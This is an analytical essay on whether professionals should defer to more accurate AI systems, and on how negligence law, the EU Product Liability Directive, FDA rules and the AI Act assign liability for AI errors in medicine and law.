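An emergency doctor who disagrees with an AI system's diagnosis may have to act before anyone can check the reasons for either view. Millar and Kerr argue that in such cases the doctor should follow the system if it has the better record, even though its designers could not have foreseen its answer. A lawyer with a week to file a brief, by contrast, has time to read every case it cites.

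### The argument for delegation

The argument for deferring to an AI system has two premises. The first is evidence-based practice, the principle that a professional should choose the option that is most likely to work, given the best available evidence. A pharmacist who recommends acetaminophen for a high fever, rather than a less effective drug, follows this principle. The second is that if a system does a well-defined task better on average than the average human expert, its record is strong evidence in favour of its next answer. If both premises hold, a professional who disagrees with the system and has no time to compare its reasons with their own should let the system decide.

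A doctor who overrules the system will sometimes be right. Millar and Kerr attribute this to moral luck, a term from the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams for cases where our judgement of people depends on things they did not control. When the doctor and the system disagree, nobody can tell before the outcome which of them is right. On this view, a doctor who overrules the system and saves the patient made no better a decision than one who does so and loses the patient.

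The argument does not cover obvious errors, such as Watson's "Toronto", or disagreements that leave time to examine both sides' reasons. It therefore leaves out much everyday use of search-connected assistants, because a doctor who asks about a dose usually has time to open the source. It applies best to emergencies and to driverless cars, Millar and Kerr's other example.

They imagine a system that is right in nine cases out of ten, while a human expert is right in seven. The table shows the expected results for 100 yes-or-no questions if the expert and the system make their errors independently.

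| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 63 | 27 |
| System wrong | 7 | 3 |

The doctor and the system disagree on 34 questions, and the system is right on 27 of those, or 79%. A doctor who always overruled the system would be right 70 times, compared with 90 for one who never did. The system keeps its advantage even if the errors are not independent, because on yes-or-no questions, a system with 20 more right answers than the doctor must be right in 20 more of their disagreements than the doctor is.

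### When overruling is more than luck

A system that is more accurate than a doctor on average can still do worse than the doctor on some group of cases. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 questions now concern drugs approved this year, the only ones on which system A fails, and the doctor is right 70% of the time on new and older drugs alike. If the doctor always follows the system, 900 answers are right. If the doctor follows it only on older drugs and relies on their own judgment for the new ones, 970 are right. The doctor can state this rule beforehand and test it, so the extra 70 do not depend on luck.

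Millar and Kerr anticipate part of this objection. They doubt that a doctor should overrule the system whenever the evidence against it seems "clear", because when experts disagree, both sides usually believe the evidence clearly supports them. That is a good reason to distrust a feeling of certainty, but not a tested rule about approval dates. The definition of evidence-based medicine they quote also combines outside research with the clinician's own expertise. If tests show that a doctor and a system do better together than the system alone, their first premise supports using both.

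A doctor with no explicit rule might still recognise weak answers. In the table, overruling the system can gain at most 7 right answers and lose at most 27. If the doctor overrules it in a share h of the 7 cases and a share f of the 27, the results improve only when

7h > 27f, or h / f > 3.9

To improve overall accuracy, the doctor therefore has to be almost four times as likely to overrule the system when it is wrong as when it is right. If the doctor overrules it 60% of the time when it is wrong and 10% of the time when it is right, accuracy rises from 90% to 91.5%. If those rates are 50% and 20%, accuracy falls to 88.1%.

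Dratsch and colleagues' experiment with radiologists suggests that this is hard to do. The most experienced group was right 82.3% of the time when the system's suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. If those rates held for a system that is right 90% of the time, these radiologists would be right about 79% of the time (0.9 × 82.3% + 0.1 × 45.5%). They would do better to accept every suggestion, which supports Millar and Kerr's case against doctors relying on instinct.

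Comparing the system with the average expert also limits the argument. A specialist who is right 95% of the time has no reason to defer to a system that is right 90% of the time.

### One error in every hospital

A different objection is that when everyone follows the same system, they all make the same mistakes. Imagine that 1,000 hospitals face the same yes-or-no question about a new drug. If each asks its own doctor, and the doctors err independently 30% of the time, about 300 hospitals will get it wrong, and almost certainly between 250 and 350. If all of them instead use one system that gives the same answer everywhere and is wrong 10% of the time, the expected number of errors falls to 100, but there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 hospitals get it wrong.

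Shared errors are also harder to notice. If 300 of 1,000 hospitals treat patients differently from the rest, somebody may ask why. But if all 1,000 make the same mistake, there is no difference to notice, and a second opinion from another hospital will repeat it. Independent opinions can make up for a lot of individual error. A majority vote among nine doctors who are each right 70% of the time and err independently would be right 90% of the time, as often as the system.

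Real doctors are less independent than this, because they learn from the same textbooks and guidelines and can share a mistake for decades. A provider can also correct a shared error everywhere at once, whereas 1,000 hospitals would have to retrain their staff. Both facts make the problem smaller, but the provider can correct an error only after somebody finds it.

For a single patient, the correlation makes no difference, since the chance of a wrong answer is 10% either way. It matters to a health service or regulator that decides for many patients at once. Such a body could limit the worst case by using two systems from different companies, although both may still give the same wrong answer if they read the same wrong web page. It could also have doctors answer a sample of questions without the system and compare their answers with the system's. Millar and Kerr consider one decision at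 a time, so their argument does not settle whether every hospital should use the same system.

### The liability paradox

If a hospital follows a system's wrong diagnosis and the patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the hospital was at fault. When a human doctor makes such a mistake, the doctor explains the decision, other experts testify about whether it was sound, and a judge weighs their evidence. Millar and Kerr expect that nobody, including the people who built the system, may be able to explain its decision in this way. The hospital could then offer only the system's track record. Millar and Kerr call this a paradox, because the track record justified relying on the system but does not explain the answer that did the harm.

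In their example, if the errors are independent, the doctor would have been right in 7 of the 10 cases where the system was wrong. Almost any patient the system harms could therefore argue against the hospital that a doctor would probably have given the right answer, even though the hospital's patients as a whole are better off with the system. This argument is weaker if doctors and systems tend to fail on the same difficult cases.

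But the paradox combines two questions: why the hospital relied on the system, and why the system gave a wrong answer. Negligence depends mainly on whether the hospital acted with reasonable care at the time, and a good record can help show that it did. A doctor who prescribes a drug that works in 90% of patients does not have to explain why it failed in a particular patient. The hospital would still need to show that the record covered patients like this one and that the system had not changed since the tests.

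The lack of an explanation is a bigger problem for a patient who wants to prove what went wrong inside the system. Even so, Millar and Kerr hesitate to require that systems provide explanations in case of a lawsuit, because such a rule might limit the good the systems could do.

### Which harms are foreseeable

To win a negligence claim, an injured person generally has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. A kind of harm is foreseeable if a careful person could have expected it, even without predicting exactly how it would happen.

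In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy knocked one of the lamps into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords allowed the claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. In the *Wagon Mound* case two years earlier, by contrast, oil spilled from a ship in Sydney Harbour caught fire and burned a wharf. The court rejected the claim for fire damage because the ship's engineers could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water.

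A developer can't escape liability just because nobody could have predicted a particular answer. If the developer knows that an assistant sometimes recommends doses that are too high, an overdose is a foreseeable kind of harm, even if nobody could predict which drug or patient it would involve.

Whether a known error rate makes an error foreseeable depends on what the rate measures. From an overall rate of 10%, a developer can expect wrong answers but cannot tell whether they will lead to overdoses, delays or no harm at all. A test that counts dangerous doses separately gives the developer much clearer notice. Foreseeability also depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Nearly every error fits the description "injury from wrong medical advice", but almost none fits one as specific as "injury because the search confused poison ivy with a comic-book character".

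Basing liability on what a developer could foresee may discourage testing, since every failure the developer finds becomes foreseeable. The law limits that incentive by also counting what a careful developer should have known, so a company that skipped an ordinary test could not use its ignorance as a defense.

Foreseeable harm does not by itself prove negligence, because no useful system is free of errors. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed a test that some American courts still use. Someone is negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

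B < P × L

In an invented example, a hospital's staff ask an assistant 200,000 questions a year. One answer in 10,000 leads to a dangerous dose, and each such dose causes $50,000 of harm, so the expected loss is 20 × $50,000, or $1 million a year. If a hand-written dose limit would prevent these overdoses for $100,000 a year, a hospital without one is probably negligent. If the only precaution available were to pay specialists $5 million a year to recheck every answer, the formula would not require it. A known error rate therefore helps a court decide which precautions were worth taking.

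### What a professional has to check

Courts usually compare a doctor with a reasonably competent doctor in the same field. Millar and Kerr ask what a "reasonable robot", the equivalent for a machine, would be. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, describe an early hint from a 1957 American case in which a car hit a pedestrian who was crossing improperly. The court remarked that a driver, however efficient, is not a mechanical robot that could have avoided the accident. This implies that a machine would have to meet a stricter standard, based on how safely it performs rather than on how careful a person was.

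For systems that only give advice, Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that the person who uses the advice would be responsible for the final decision. A doctor who gives the standard treatment can defend that choice by pointing to what other doctors do, even if the system's unusual advice was correct, while one who follows unusual advice that proves wrong can point only to the system's record. This legal risk discourages doctors from relying on unusual recommendations, at least until competent doctors routinely follow such systems. After that, ignoring one could itself become negligent.

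Lawyers have more explicit duties. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A tool's good record does not replace that inquiry, and courts have fined lawyers for citing cases that AI tools invented.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' general duties of competence, confidentiality, supervision and honesty towards courts to generative AI. How much a lawyer has to check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool's summaries on a sample of contracts may not have to reread every contract in a large set. This is a limited version of the argument from track records, and it does not justify citing a case in court without reading it. The opinion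 is advisory, because each state sets its own rules for lawyers.

A client who loses because of a false citation may sue the lawyer for negligence, but usually has to prove that the case would have gone better without it. If the client had a weak case, the client may receive nothing even if the court fines the lawyer.

### Product defects and proof of cause

An injured person may also want to sue the company that made the system. Fernández Llorca and colleagues distinguish three bases for such claims.

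| Basis | What the injured person has to prove, besides the harm |
|---|---|
| Fault | Someone intentionally or carelessly caused it |
| Strict liability | It came from a risk for which the law makes someone responsible |
| Product liability | The product was defective and the defect caused it |

They argue that proving fault, defect or cause can be very difficult with AI, even when the maker hands over its documents, training data and logs. Their case studies are cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education, but a search-connected assistant raises similar problems. If it gives a wrong dose, the error might come from a web page, the retriever, the model's stored knowledge or the hospital's own instructions. By the time of a trial, someone may have edited the page and the provider may have replaced the model. Even if neither has changed, the same question might produce a different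 answer, so a log of the retrieved passages and the model version would be much better evidence than asking again.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes such claims easier. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that isn't used purely for professional purposes. A patient harmed by an overdose could therefore claim under the directive, but a client who loses money because of an invented court case would have to rely on other law.

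A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people may expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider its instructions, its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning. The claimant still has to prove the defect and the causal link, but the directive helps in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the maker fails to do so.
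- If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The maker can rebut each presumption, but it can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract. A doctor's failure to check the answer does not reduce what the maker owes the patient.

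The directive also has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict it. Because the defence concerns the defect and not the individual answer, it would probably fail if ordinary tests could have shown that the assistant gives dangerous doses, even if the maker could not have foreseen a particular wrong dose. Under the directive, a court can find a defect without finding a bug in the code, as long as the product is less safe than people are entitled to expect, whereas Millar and Kerr had suggested that errors like the wrong dose involve no defect in the usual sense.

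Courts have yet to decide whether a wrong answer counts as a defect in the software or only as wrong information. In the *Krone* case (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The new directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. However, an assistant generates its advice with software, which the directive explicitly covers, so a patient harmed by that advice has a stronger argument than the newspaper's reader did.

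EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and not all are ready. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Delays leave claimants uncertain, because a directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until a country puts them into its own law.

The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while centre-right members opposed more regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, one of the Socialist members, about the gaps that the withdrawal left, including how to divide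 responsibility among the companies that build, supply and use a system.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a US discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. If enacted, it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. When a doctor asks a model about a patient, the patient might count as a third party, but it is less clear that a wrong answer would count as an "action".

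### Rules for medical software and high-risk systems

Other rules apply before anyone suffers harm. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. The FDA issued its current interpretation of the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that to qualify, software must let health professionals review the basis of a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

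This condition conflicts with the argument for delegation, which is that doctors should rely on a record when they can't review the reasons. The exemption is also narrow in emergencies, where that argument is strongest. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours would still need FDA review before sale, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

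The FDA's 2026 guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version toward software that gives a single recommendation. If only that recommendation is clinically appropriate, the agency will generally not enforce its device rules, provided the software meets the other conditions (Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026)). Citing sources may help an assistant qualify, but a citation helps a doctor review the advice only if the cited page supports it. An exemption from device rules does not protect a hospital or developer from a negligence claim.

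The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, automatic logs and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, which includes systems that help judges research and interpret the law but not ordinary research tools for lawyers. It postponed them until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, including many AI-based medical devices.

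One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the high-risk standards by October 2026. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

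The delay also affects people who claim compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a defect if a product doesn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question. Claimants can't use the AI Act's high-risk duties for this until those duties apply, so they have to rely on other rules, such as those for medical devices.

### When nobody is to blame

Even with better liability rules, an answer can cause harm when everyone involved has taken reasonable care. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) traces the idea to Andreas Matthias, who argued that when machines learn from experience, their designers lose the control that normally makes them responsible. If so, society would have to either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

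A European Commission report that Danaher describes divides the problem into five gaps. After a harm, there may be nobody to account for it publicly, nobody to blame and nobody to pay. Beforehand, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent it and nobody in the habit of taking responsibility. The law can fill some of these gaps without filling the others. Strict liability can make a company pay for an overdose even if nobody there deserves blame. A hospital can also name someone to monitor an AI assistant's errors.

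Daniel Tigard, another philosopher, denies that there is a gap. If the harm traces back to people, they can be responsible for it, and if it doesn't, the demand to blame someone is mistaken. This is a reasonable reply about blame, but a patient who needs further treatment still needs somebody to pay for it, whether or not anybody did wrong.

Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He considers a doctor who can save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old but not both. Either choice leaves a serious moral duty unmet, and letting a machine decide could spare the doctor some of the psychological burden. But most errors that search-connected assistants make do not involve such a choice. Recommending ten times the safe dose satisfies no competing duty, so his argument does not justify having nobody responsible for preventing that error.
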